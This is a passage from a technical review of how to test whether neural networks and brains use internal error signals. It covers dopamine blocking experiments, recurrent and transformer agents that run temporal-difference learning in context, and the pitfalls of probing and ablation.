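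Duplicate signals are a problem for any definition of use based on removing a signal. Let e₁ and e₂ be two copies of an error, both equal to 0.4, and let the next layer respond to whichever is larger. Deleting e₁ has no effect because the layer still receives 0.4 from e₂. But raising e₁ to 0.9 changes the layer's response, and so does deleting both copies. The network uses e₁, since its computation depends on e₁ across a range of possible values. A copy that nothing reads would fail all three tests. Harding notes that back-up mechanisms in later layers can also cancel an intervention's effect, and suggests checking how each layer's predictions change before looking at the final output.

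A network may also begin to use an error signal only after further training. If a developer fine-tunes the first agent and one later weight on e changes from 0 to 0.1, the agent begins to use a signal it already had. Before fine-tuning, the signal was only available for use, meaning that training could lead the agent to use it. Any claim of use therefore applies to a particular version of a network.

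The hardest case is a signal that the network uses as a measure of general confidence. Kumaran and colleagues link a graded confidence signal in Gemma to both error detection and self-correction, so confidence can be useful. But a model might also respond to low confidence by hedging, refusing to answer or deferring to the user. It can use the signal in all these ways without treating a particular answer as wrong.

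For example, *Room to Reconsider* compared Qwen3-4B's average activations when it kept a right answer under challenge and when it abandoned one, then added multiples of the difference at layer 18. When the model kept more right answers, it also corrected fewer wrong ones. This trade-off stayed the same when the researchers removed the part of the direction shared with a "wrong answer" direction and, in a separate test, when they added a direction for changing answers when wrong. In Qwen3-8B, even random directions of equal size made the rates of abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones rise or fall together. These interventions seem to have made the models more or less likely to change answers in general.

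The trade-off alone doesn't rule out an error signal. If an experimenter adds the same amount of "wrong" to every answer, a model that uses the signal as error should withdraw right answers as well as wrong ones. Removing the wrong-answer component made no difference, which is stronger evidence against one. An experimenter could also multiply the signal. If it averages 0.2 after right answers and 0.8 after wrong ones, adding 0.5 to both leaves the gap at 0.6, but doubling both widens it to 1.2. Doubling should therefore improve the model's choice of which answers to revise if the model uses the signal as error, but not if the signal is a general willingness to revise that is equally strong after right and wrong answers.

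An intervention that makes a model correct itself more often doesn't necessarily act on an error signal. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) steered a model along a direction associated with conversational role while the model processed its own error. Stronger steering made the model correct itself more often, while a random direction had little effect. But the paper interprets the direction as a general feature of conversational role. The direction may control whether the model acts on error information held elsewhere in the network.

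### What use as error predicts

If a system uses a signal as error, an experimenter who creates a false error should be able to predict the result. For the third agent, let ε be an amount that the experimenter adds to the TD error, and let α be the fraction of the error that the agent learns from. Its new value for the state it has just left is

V_new(s) = V(s) + α(δ + ε).

When the outcome is exactly as predicted, δ = 0 and the agent should learn nothing. If the experimenter adds ε = 0.5 to the error and α = 0.1, the agent will raise its estimate by 0.05, as if the outcome had been better than expected. Doubling ε should double the change, and making ε negative should reverse it. Only the prediction that appeared to be wrong should change. If every value rises by 0.05, the experimenter has probably just made the agent more optimistic.

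If a model uses a mistake signal, raising the signal just after the third of five right answers should make the model go back to that answer, and lowering it after a wrong answer should make the model leave the mistake uncorrected. The prediction for a surprise signal is weaker because surprise has no sign. Raising it artificially should make the system respond as it does to an unlikely event, perhaps by learning faster, but surprise can't determine which way an estimate should move.

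These tests have an awkward ambiguity. The TD error with a false error added is

δ + ε = (r + ε) + γV(s') − V(s),

which is also the error the agent would have had if the reward had been larger by ε. An agent that has received a false error will learn exactly as if it had received a bigger reward. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a separate measure of how the system values the reward itself.

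### Dopamine as the model case

Neuroscientists have been running tests like these on dopamine for more than a decade. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the original recordings from monkeys. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, did not change their firing after a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, when a reward is late, the neurons fire less at the expected time and then fire in a burst when the reward arrives. The error can therefore be decoded from the neurons. To test whether the brain uses it, researchers turned to blocking, an effect that Leon Kamin discovered in rats.

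Blocking is easiest to follow with numbers from a simple learning model that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in the 1970s. In the model, an animal's prediction is the sum of the values of all the cues present, and each of those values changes by a fraction (here 0.1) of the error.

1. A rat hears a tone and then receives sugar worth 1. After 20 repetitions, the tone's value is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.
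2. A light now comes on together with the tone, and the same sugar follows. The rat already predicts 0.88, so the error is only 0.12 and the light gains 0.012.
3. A control rat also receives the light, a tone and sugar, but this tone is new to it. It predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and the light gains 0.1.
4. The experimenter presents the light alone. The control rat goes looking for sugar much more than the first rat does.

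The light and the sugar occurred together equally often for both rats, so pairing alone can't explain why they learned different amounts about the light. The first rat's knowledge of the tone blocked learning about the light. Increasing the reward can restore that learning, which is called unblocking. If the sugar is worth 1.5 when the light first appears, the first rat's error is 0.62 and the light gains 0.062.

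Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried to unblock learning without changing the sugar. They used a virus to make rats' dopamine neurons respond to light from an optical fibre in the brain. The rats spent about two weeks learning that a sound predicted sugar water, then four days with the sound and a flashing lamp together. During those four days, each delivery of sugar water came with one second of laser pulses, which made the dopamine neurons fire faster when they would normally have stayed at their usual rate. One control group received the same pulses but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to light. Another had responsive neurons but received the pulses between trials.

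A day later, the researchers presented the lamp without sugar or laser pulses. On the first trial, the rats that had received a false error spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and averaged over all three test trials, the difference between groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tested what happened when the true error was negative. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound. The researchers stimulated other rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar water didn't come, and these rats kept responding much more than the controls, though not quite as much as before. Among rats that received nothing, the difference persisted the next day without stimulation. Among rats given plain water, the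 stimulated ones still reached the port faster the next day but no longer spent more time there.

A bigger reward could explain these results just as well as a false error. To check, the researchers gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally and stimulated the dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the stimulation probably hadn't made the sugar water more valuable. They also didn't spend more time at the port before the cue, which counts against a general attraction to the place where they were stimulated. However, rats will work for the same stimulation alone, so it can act as a reward in other settings. The experiments also used a fixed strength of stimulation in each task, so they couldn't show that larger false errors cause more learning. The evidence on sign is better, since Dudhabhate and Costa report that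 inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics negative errors.

Dopamine might instead carry the value of a cue. Dopamine neurons respond both to reward and to cues that predict it, and their response to a cue could be either a prediction or an error. Silencing the neurons just as a familiar cue begins can distinguish these explanations. If their activity carries the prediction, the rat should no longer expect the reward, so the reward should surprise it and blocking should fail. If their activity is an error, blocking should still occur, but the rat should no longer learn from the familiar cue about a new cue that comes before it. When neuroscientists ran both tests on rats, blocking still occurred and learning about the earlier cue was impaired, as the error account predicts.

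It is less clear what the error is about. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports a blocking experiment that began without any reward. Rats learned that cue A came before cue X, and then saw A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Normally the rats would learn nothing about C. In eight rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons when X began. They later paired X with food. These rats then went to the food port when they encountered C, so they had evidently learned that C led to X. They would also press a lever to produce X, but they pressed no more for C than for a comparison cue. The false error had produced learning about what followed C without making C itself valuable.

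The two explanations predicted opposite results in a second experiment. Too many pairings of two neutral cues weaken a rat's later response to the first cue. If dopamine speeds up ordinary learning about events, stimulation should weaken the response, as extra pairings do, whereas if dopamine adds value, stimulation should strengthen it. With stimulation, the usual response disappeared. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that dopamine acts as a teaching signal in these situations, but not as the value error in the TD formula. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* also reports that dopamine is critical to learning about events without reward. So a signal can pass a test for use as an error signal even if researchers are wrong about which error it carries.

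A network may also use an error signal for only some behaviours. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice to choose left or right. Each choice usually led to its own port, and the ports' chances of reward switched from time to time. The animals' dopamine signals closely resembled reward prediction errors, and rewards strongly influenced their next choices. But stimulating or inhibiting the dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not affect later choices. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a neural network model in which one part infers from recent rewards which port is currently better, and another uses prediction errors to learn what to do in each situation. A well-trained mouse could therefore use a reward to infer which port was better and switch sides without needing the error.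 Testing dopamine only in this task might have suggested that the brain does not use the signal at all.

### The same test in a network

The equivalent of Steinberg's experiment would need a network that can learn through changes in its activations, as Jensen's gambling agent did. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes another such network. A dopamine-like training signal adjusts the weights of a recurrent network until its activations implement a second learning algorithm. The experimenter would need to create the false error in this second algorithm, because changing the training signal would only show that the training program uses that signal.

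The experiment could go like this:

1. Within one episode, pair cue A with a reward until the network fully predicts it.
2. Present A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same reward. Check that the network learns little about X compared with a control episode in which A is new.
3. Repeat the episode, but when the reward arrives with A and X, push the candidate error signal up to the level it normally reaches after an unexpected reward.
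4. Remove the intervention, present X alone, and measure how much reward the network expects or how often it chooses X.

If the network uses the signal as an error, the push should raise X's value. A larger push should raise it more, a negative push should lower it, and the values of cues absent from the trial should not change. The same push between trials should not change X's value, and neither should a random push of equal size. In place of the flavour test, the experimenter can check that the push leaves the network's encoding of the reward unchanged. With a network, unlike a rat, the experimenter can also replay exactly the same episode with and without the false error.

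The second step matters because not every network that learns will show blocking. A network that only counts how often each cue comes before a reward would give X full credit. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares rules that correct errors with rules that only record which things occur together, using linear transformers, which store associations in a running memory. In one series of calculations, the error-correcting rules produced blocking at every setting, although it became weak when the cues overlapped heavily. There was no blocking under the other rules. Trained networks with an error-correcting rule also showed blocking. Because that rule was built into their architecture, these networks would be useful for testing the full procedure before trying it on a network that might have learned an error signal for itself.

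No published experiment appears to have carried out the whole procedure on a learned error signal. Demircan and colleagues came closest by intervening on the TD latents they had found in Llama. They report that these latents are causally involved in computing both TD errors and the values of actions. This is evidence that Llama uses the latents, and an error signal should affect values. A blocking experiment would also test whether a false error makes Llama learn about a cue that it would otherwise not learn about.

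## Error signals in reinforcement-learning agents

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn from TD error, but usually the training program computes the error and the network that chooses the actions never receives it. Networks that continue to learn after training has fixed their weights are more likely to use TD error themselves. In one family of small transformers, we can follow the error by hand from layer to layer.

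### When only the trainer reads the error

In DQN and actor-critic agents, the consumer of δ is the training program. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, can't use the error of a move to choose that move, because the reward and the next state haven't arrived yet. The delay is even longer in proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a popular form of actor-critic training. Its advantage is usually a weighted sum of TD errors,

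A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The training program can calculate this only after the agent has played on for many more steps.

The policy could contain at most the error from its previous move, and a probe might well find it there. The DQN that plays Atari games has no memory, but it receives the last four screens as a single input, and many games display the score. Its input can therefore include the old state, the new state and the reward. But the error is of little use to the network if the screens show everything relevant, because the best move then depends only on the current state. An error is more useful when relevant information is hidden. For example, an unexpected loss might reveal that an opponent is stronger than it looked.

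Curiosity modules compute surprise instead of TD error, but again it is the training program that uses the signal. Pathak and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2017 for games with rare rewards. A small network predicts some features of the next state from the current state and the action. The training program then gives the agent an extra reward proportional to the squared error. If the module predicts features (0.2, 0.5) and the next state has (0.6, 0.2), the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. For a prediction with normally distributed noise of fixed size, the squared error equals −log p up to a scale factor and a constant, so it measures surprise in the sense used here.

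The surprise affects training by raising the reward, which raises δ and so makes the surprising action more probable in future. Without the module, the agent would explore differently and learn something else. But after training, an experimenter can delete the module and the agent will play exactly as before. Whether "the agent" uses surprise therefore depends on whether the term means the whole training system or just the finished policy. The distinction is less clear in some designs, such as DeepMind's Agent57, which also feeds the curiosity reward to the policy as an input, so the policy could learn to respond to novelty directly.

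### Recurrent agents that learn with fixed weights

An internal error could be more useful to an agent that has to learn during a game without changing its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, built several such agents around an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In the simplest experiment, which resembled Jensen's gambling task, the agent chose between two slot machines for 100 turns. Each machine's probability of paying out was drawn at random at the start of each episode. At every turn the LSTM received its last action, its last reward and the turn number. The researchers trained the weights with an actor-critic algorithm over 20,000 episodes, then fixed them and tested the agent on 300 new episodes.

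With its weights fixed, the agent still learned which machine was better. It lost less reward through poor choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the optimal method. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. So the agent needed the reward input but, like Jensen's agent, may not have computed an error from it.

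Another experiment seems at first to provide evidence of an error. The payout probabilities now changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the agent's choices:

V_new = V + α(r − V).

The fitted learning rate α was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, which makes sense because old outcomes go out of date sooner. The agent had learned to adjust how much it learned from each outcome. The fit improved further when the model allowed for some choices unrelated to value, which suggests that the LSTM did not follow the rule exactly.

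Even a perfect fit would not have shown that the LSTM represents r − V, because the same rule can be written as

V_new = (1 − α)V + αr.

A recurrent network can update its value estimate V after a reward r in two equivalent ways. It can compute the error r − V and add a fraction α of that error to V, or it can keep a fraction 1 − α of V and add α times r. If V = 0.5, r = 1 and α = 0.1, both methods give 0.55. Agents using either method make the same choices in every possible episode, but with the second method no activation ever holds the error. An LSTM is well suited to the second method because its gates control how much of its old state to keep and how much new input to add.

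An intervention could tell these two mechanisms apart. Suppose a network of the second kind holds V = 0.5 and r = 1 in two separate units. A probe with weights (−1, 1) correctly reads an error of 0.5. Removing that direction from the activations replaces both numbers with their average, 0.75, so the next estimate is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.75, whereas the normal update would give 0.55. In a network that stores the error in its own unit and adds a tenth of it to V, deleting the error stops learning and leaves the estimate at 0.5. An experimenter who checked only whether behaviour changed would conclude that both networks use the error.

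Some of the agents clearly used reward for something other than correcting a value. In one task with eleven machines, one of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout identified the best machine. For instance, a reward of 0.2 meant that machine 2 paid 5. The trained agent tried the eleventh machine once and then went straight to the best one. A simple error-correcting learner that expected machine 11's average payout of 0.55 would have computed an error of 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35, lowered its estimate for machine 11 and learned nothing about machine 2.

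The procedure an agent learns can also differ from the one used to train it. Wang and colleagues gave an LSTM agent the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish habit from planning. One first move usually leads to state A and occasionally to state B, and the other does the reverse. Suppose an agent makes the move that usually leads to A, ends up in B by chance and finds a reward there. An agent that simply reinforces rewarded moves will repeat the move. An agent that uses the structure of the task will switch, because the other move is more likely to lead back to B. The LSTM switched, although its actor-critic trainer used no model of the task. The researchers acknowledge that planning isn't the only explanation. An agent could also learn to infer from recent rewards which state is currently more likely to give a reward, as the mice in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' experiment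 seem to have done. In either case, an experimenter who searched the LSTM for the trainer's δ might be looking for a quantity that the learned algorithm never computes.

In the 2018 theory of Wang and colleagues, the dopamine error adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex. DeepMind (2018) presented the theory as giving dopamine a larger role than teaching the value of past actions. But this doesn't imply that the second learning algorithm, which runs in the cortex's activity, has its own error signal. The 2016 experiments can't settle this either, because they tested the agents' behaviour and removed only the reward input.

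### A transformer that runs TD learning

In one kind of network, the error signal and the part that uses it are both visible in the weights. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that estimate the value of a state from a record of experience in the prompt. These transformers use linear attention, which omits the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

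The prompt is a table of numbers. Each column describes one step of experience: the features φ of a state, the features φ' of the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward R. A final column contains the features of the query, the state whose value the network should estimate, with zeros underneath. The estimate is V(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a list of weights that start at zero. These weights belong to the value estimate that the transformer is working out, not to the transformer itself.

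The researchers found weights for the transformer that change only the bottom row of the table. Let y_j be the bottom number in column j. Each layer replaces it with

y_j + (α/n) Σ y_i φ_i·(γφ'_j − φ_j),

where n is the number of steps in the record, the sum runs over those steps, and α is a step size. This is equivalent to updating the value weights by

w_new = w + (α/n) Σ y_i φ_i

and then adding (w_new − w)·(γφ'_j − φ_j) to y_j. At the start, w = 0 and y_j = R_j. The changes add up from layer to layer, so at every later point

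y_j = R_j + γw·φ'_j − w·φ_j = δ_j.

The bottom row therefore holds the TD error for each step of experience. The next layer uses those errors to update the estimate, as a TD learning algorithm does. The query column has no reward or next state, so its bottom number is −V, and the network reverses the sign to give the answer.

One example is a record with a single step from a state with feature 1, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. With α = 0.5, the error in the first layer is 1 and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. This update also reduces the error to 0.5, so the second layer adds only 0.25. The table also gives the results of two interventions made just after the first layer.

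| Layers completed | Error in the bottom row | Value estimate | Estimate if the error is set to 0 | Estimate if 0.2 is added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.025 |

Setting the error to zero stops learning immediately, even though the features are still in the prompt. Adding a false error of 0.2 raises the next estimate by 0.1. A false error of 0.4 would raise it by 0.2, and a negative one would lower it. If two states share no features, a false error for one has no immediate effect on the value of the other. The network therefore meets the conditions for using the signal as an error.

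The false error also causes an extreme form of the ambiguity described earlier. With more layers, the estimate in the last column approaches 1.2, as if the reward had been 1.2. In rats, experimenters could check separately whether stimulation had made the sugar water more valuable. No such check is possible in this network, because the bottom row holds the reward only at the start, each layer overwrites it with the error, and no other copy remains.

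With two states, errors travel backwards as in ordinary TD learning, except that the network needs extra layers where an ordinary agent would need repeated updates. Suppose state B leads to state A without a reward, A leads to a reward of 1 and the end of the game, γ is 0.9 and each layer corrects half the error. After one layer, A is worth 0.5 and B is still worth 0. B's error is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the second layer raises B to 0.225.

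### Does training produce the same mechanism?

A construction proves only that some weights would run TD learning. Training might find others that estimate values just as well without running it. Wang and colleagues note that their training did not force the transformer to use TD learning internally, just as a DQN's training does not dictate how the network computes its action values.

They trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated chains of ten states. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the construction, apart from an overall scaling. Models with two and four layers gave the same result. A single-layer model learned a simpler set of weights, which makes sense because the first layer has no earlier estimate to correct, so its "error" is just the reward. The training tasks also had to vary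 enough, since TD learning did not appear when every task had the same transitions or the same state features.

This evidence differs from a successful probe because it concerns the weights. If the weights match the construction, the next layer must read the bottom row, and the effect of zeroing that row follows from the algebra. The case is less clear for models whose layers have separate weights, because their deeper layers departed from the construction even though their estimates were close to those of TD learning. The researchers also trained transformers with ordinary softmax attention, but compared only the models' outputs with those of TD learning, which can't show where an error is stored.

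A transformer can learn to compute a TD error that its training program never used. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) trained 30-layer transformers with either TD error or Monte Carlo learning. Monte Carlo learning compares each estimate with the total discounted reward that followed, so it never computes r + γV(s') − V(s). Over 20 runs of each, both methods led to nearly the same weights, and those weights implemented TD learning. This is evidence that the transformer in the experiments above did not simply copy its trainer, which also used TD error.

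These models are far simpler than most agents. They estimate values but don't choose actions, and the prompt lines up each state with its successor and reward. Two papers from 2026 relax some of these limits and locate the error in different places.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version with softmax attention. Each column holds the reward R, the discounted value of the next state and the value of the current state in three rows. Each layer combines them with the weights (1, 1, −1) to form R + γV(s') − V(s), which it uses to update the values. If the three rows contain 1, 0 and 0.5, the layer computes an error of 0.5. No row stores the error, so an experimenter who looked at individual rows would miss it, while a linear probe would recover it by doing the subtraction itself. The usual objection, that the probe computes the error rather than the network,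 would be misleading here because the network does the same subtraction with the same weights.

The evidence from trained softmax models is weaker than the evidence from linear attention. Xie and colleagues trained three-layer models in five runs and chose the point in training at which the weights most resembled the construction. At that point, the three important weights had the expected signs (plus, plus and minus). But the researchers had fixed some other weights in advance to stop the model from overwriting its features or rewards, so training found the subtraction in a network that already had a suitable layout for it.

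Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended the approach to learning how to act. Their single-layer transformer takes a record of experience and the current weights w of a value function, and returns improved weights. A program outside the transformer then uses the new weights to choose actions and collect more experience. Liang and Lai constructed versions for actor-critic learning and for SARSA, which applies TD learning to the values of actions.

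In the SARSA version, the error appears as an attention score. To decide how strongly each step of experience should influence the result, the attention mechanism computes

r + γw·φ' − w·φ,

with φ and φ' now describing pairs of states and actions. This is the TD error for that step. The layer multiplies it by φ, averages over the steps and adds the result to w. Before the layer runs, the features and w sit in different columns, and the error depends on their product. A linear probe on the residual stream would not recover it when w varies, although the network uses the error by design. Someone studying this network would have to look at the attention scores.

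Liang and Lai trained their models to imitate SARSA and actor-critic updates, which makes it less surprising that the models learned to compute TD errors. The trained weights matched the structure of the construction, and the models performed well on new tasks. The result shows that a transformer can learn this mechanism when trained on the correct outputs, but not that it would learn it without that supervision.

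### An agent that learned another way

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found no sign of standard value learning in a transformer that learned from rewards in its prompt. They trained a three-layer model with softmax attention on two kinds of navigation task, a 5 × 5 grid and a branching maze with up to 127 states. The prompt recorded an agent's wandering as a set of memories, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A final query gave the agent's current location, and the model learned in training to output the best action. The state descriptions in the test tasks were new, so the model had to learn the layout and the position of the reward from the prompt.

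In the grid, the model performed nearly as well as possible after encountering the reward once, and it did better than two conventional agents trained on the same records until their learning had converged. When the prompt contained a roundabout route, the model took the shortest path more than 60% of the time, compared with 2% for random choices.

To test for value learning, Fang and Rajan trained linear probes on the activations at the query to predict the value of the current location. This value is γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the reward. In the grid, the value probe was accurate, but another probe did better at predicting the same formula with straight-line distance in place of d. The agent can't move diagonally, so the true value depends on the number of moves, not straight-line distance. The researchers concluded that the value probe was probably reading the model's map of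 the grid.

In the maze, probes recovered values well only when the discount factor γ was 0.4. A state one move from the reward is then worth 0.4, a state three moves away 0.064, and a state six moves away 0.004, so value gives almost no guidance over most of the maze. With γ = 0.8, which would give useful guidance farther away, the probe explained at most 53% of the variance.

In the grid, Fang and Rajan then prevented the attention query from reading memories of particular states and measured how much worse the model's choice of action became. In the second layer, blocking memories near the current location or the goal made the choice worse, while blocking memories along the path between them made little difference. By this layer, probes could also decode the agent's position and the angle to the goal from the activations. Fang and Rajan suggest that the model builds a map, computes the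 direction of the goal and chooses an action that leads that way.

The model solved the maze differently. In the full maze, only the six states on the route from the root to the reward require a turn into a left or right branch. In every other state, the best action is to go back towards the root. A probe could decode from a memory's activations whether that memory was on the route. The probe became accurate first near the reward and at the far end of the maze, and later in between. The model appears to mark the memories on the route while it processes the prompt, then check for a mark when it acts.

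To test this, the researchers forced the query in the last layer to read only memories involving the current state. On the route, this did not change the model's output. Nor did allowing only memories that belonged to the route, whether the recorded move went towards the reward or away from it. When they allowed only memories that did not belong to the route, the output got worse. This is good evidence that the model acts on something in the route memories, although blocking a whole memory removes more than the mark.

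These results don't rule out an error signal, because Fang and Rajan probed for value but not for TD error, and a linear probe can miss values that the network stores in another form. Still, the behaviour and the interventions both fit a method that doesn't need values. The contrast with the TD transformers may come from their different training objectives. Training a network to output values favours correcting its estimates, while training it to output the best action allows any shortcut that works in its mazes.

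### Value probes and unit ablations

Value is easy to decode from many trained agents because their value estimate is already a linear readout of the last hidden layer. A probe trained on that layer may only reproduce that readout. In PPO agents, the policy output is often computed from the same layer, but it may not depend on the direction that encodes value. A probe that recovers V(s) also recovers only one of the three terms of the temporal-difference error δ.

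Some interventions on PPO agents link features that affect the value estimate to behaviour. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, a simple platform game. They used the agent's value estimate to identify features that responded to hazards such as enemies and buzzsaws, then edited the network's weights to blind it to one hazard at a time. The edited agent failed more often because of the hazard it could no longer detect. This shows that the agent used features that lowered its value estimate, but it might detect a buzzsaw and decide when to jump without using the estimate itself.

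An interpretable unit need not be important. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues deleted individual units from image classifiers and measured the loss in accuracy. Units that responded selectively to one class of image, such as cats, were no more important than units with no obvious meaning. The same could easily be true in a game-playing agent. A unit whose activity rose when rewards were larger than expected and fell when they were smaller would be worth testing, but that pattern would not predict whether deleting the unit would affect the agent's performance.

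No published study appears to have decoded a TD error from a deep reinforcement-learning agent and then removed it to see what the agent could no longer do. The TD transformers come closest, because their weights show which parts of the network use the error, but most of them only estimate values. The best evidence from intervening on a signal first found by decoding comes from dopamine neurons and from the TD latents in Llama, a language model that was never trained on the task in which they appeared.

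## Ablation as a test of necessity

An ablation experiment removes a signal from a network's activations and measures what the network can no longer do. If deleting an agent's TD error stops it from learning, but deleting other signals of similar size does not, the agent probably needs the TD error to learn. However, the result can depend on which method the experimenter uses to delete the signal.

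### Three ways to remove a signal

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. If a unit's activation normally varies between 4 and 6 as the error changes, zero is a value that later layers may never have received from it in training. If the network's output then gets worse, the cause could be the missing information about the error or just the unfamiliar value.

Mean ablation instead sets the unit to its average of 5, which removes the variation but keeps the usual level. This is not always safer, because a unit that switches between 0 and 10 also averages 5, a value it never normally takes. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares the two methods on reward models, which score language models' responses, and reports that mean ablation gave more variable results.

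Often the signal lies along a direction v in the space of activations and not in a single unit. The experimenter can then project it out:

h' = h − (h·v)v,

where v has length 1. The formula subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product is 2 and h' = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The product of h' with v is zero, so a probe that reads along v now gives the same output for every input. To keep the usual level, the experimenter can add back the average of h·v times v.

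A TD error of zero means that the outcome matched the estimate. Whether an ablation produces that state depends on how the network encodes the error. An SAE latent can't fall below zero, so a latent that tracks both positive and negative errors needs a positive baseline. Suppose it equals 0.5 + 0.5δ for errors δ between −1 and 1. Setting it to zero then puts the network in the state that normally follows the worst possible outcome, δ = −1. If the latent instead equals δ for positive errors and zero otherwise, setting it to zero does represent "no error", but the ablation removes only the positive errors.

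Supplying false information can have a much larger effect than removing information. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated agents that learned which of four slot machines currently paid best, then trained neural networks to predict the agents' choices. Xie also knew the agents' true decision rule and could edit the rewards fed into it. For agents that chose by learned reward alone, swapping in another agent's rewards raised the average surprisal of the real choices under the rule by 2.06. Setting every reward to 50, the long-run average, raised it by only 1.04.

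The agents depended on reward to the same degree in both tests, and the difference comes from the choice rule, which gives the machine with the highest estimated value a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. When every reward is 50, all four estimates stay equal, so each choice has a probability of 0.25 and a surprise of −log 0.25, or 1.39. Another agent's rewards often give the wrong machine the highest estimate, and a choice with probability 0.025 has a surprise of 3.69.

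Which edit had the larger effect depended on the trained network. Swapping in another agent's rewards raised a small transformer's surprise by 0.09, and deleting the rewards from its input raised it by 0.22. For a fine-tuned Llama model, the swap had the larger effect (0.21 against 0.15). Deletion also raised the transformer's surprise by 0.26 when it was predicting agents that ignored rewards, so some of the effect of deletion must have come from disturbing the input format. Xie edited inputs, not activations, but an experimenter who deletes an internal signal must also choose what to put in its place.

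### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

When performance falls after an ablation, the network must have depended on something the ablation changed. To conclude that it depended on the error, the experimenter must know that the ablation removed the error and little else, as Harding requires. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's.) They measure both with validation probes, which they train on different data than they use for the probes that guide the ablation.

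After a perfect removal, a validation probe should find every possible value of the property equally likely. If the property has k possible values,

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · TV(after, equal).

TV is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Selectivity concerns a property that the ablation should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before)/m,

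where m is the largest distance that was possible. Suppose an experimenter tries to delete a mistake signal, but a validation probe still gives a 90% chance that the answer is wrong. The distance from 50:50 is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2(0.4) = 0.2. Meanwhile, the probability that the question is hard drops from 80% to 60%. That is a distance of 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. A fall in performance after this ablation would say little about mistakes.

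Canby and colleagues tried several methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", so they targeted the subject's grammatical number and measured collateral damage to the number of the nearer noun, "keys". The table gives four of their results for BERT's final layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
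|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Projects out a probe's direction, trains a new probe on the remainder, and repeats | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Finds and removes a small set of directions that linear probes rely on | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Uses INLP's probes to push the activations to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Changes the activations to fool a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The two methods that delete the property left much of it in place, while FGSM damaged the other noun's number. In general, the methods that did better on the two measures combined also changed BERT's choice of verb more. So a weak ablation can make a property look unused even when the network relies on it heavily. Nonlinear methods such as FGSM scored highest overall in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12, so projecting out one direction may be a poor test in the middle of a network.

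Canby and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is trying to delete grammatical number at all. Every English noun is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like the ones that deletion produces. This is less of a problem for TD error because outcomes often match expectations, so an experimenter can compare the ablated activations with real ones from moments when δ was close to zero.

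Collateral damage is the greater worry for TD error because its components are useful on their own. In the earlier example, three units hold a reward of 1, a new value of 0.2 and an old value of 0.6, and a probe with weights (1, 1, −1) reads a TD error that the network never computes. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the units to (0.8, 0, 0.8). The probe now reads zero, but the ablation has also removed a fifth of the reward and all of the new value. If the network uses the new value to choose its next move, it will play worse, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it needed the TD error.

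### When nothing changes

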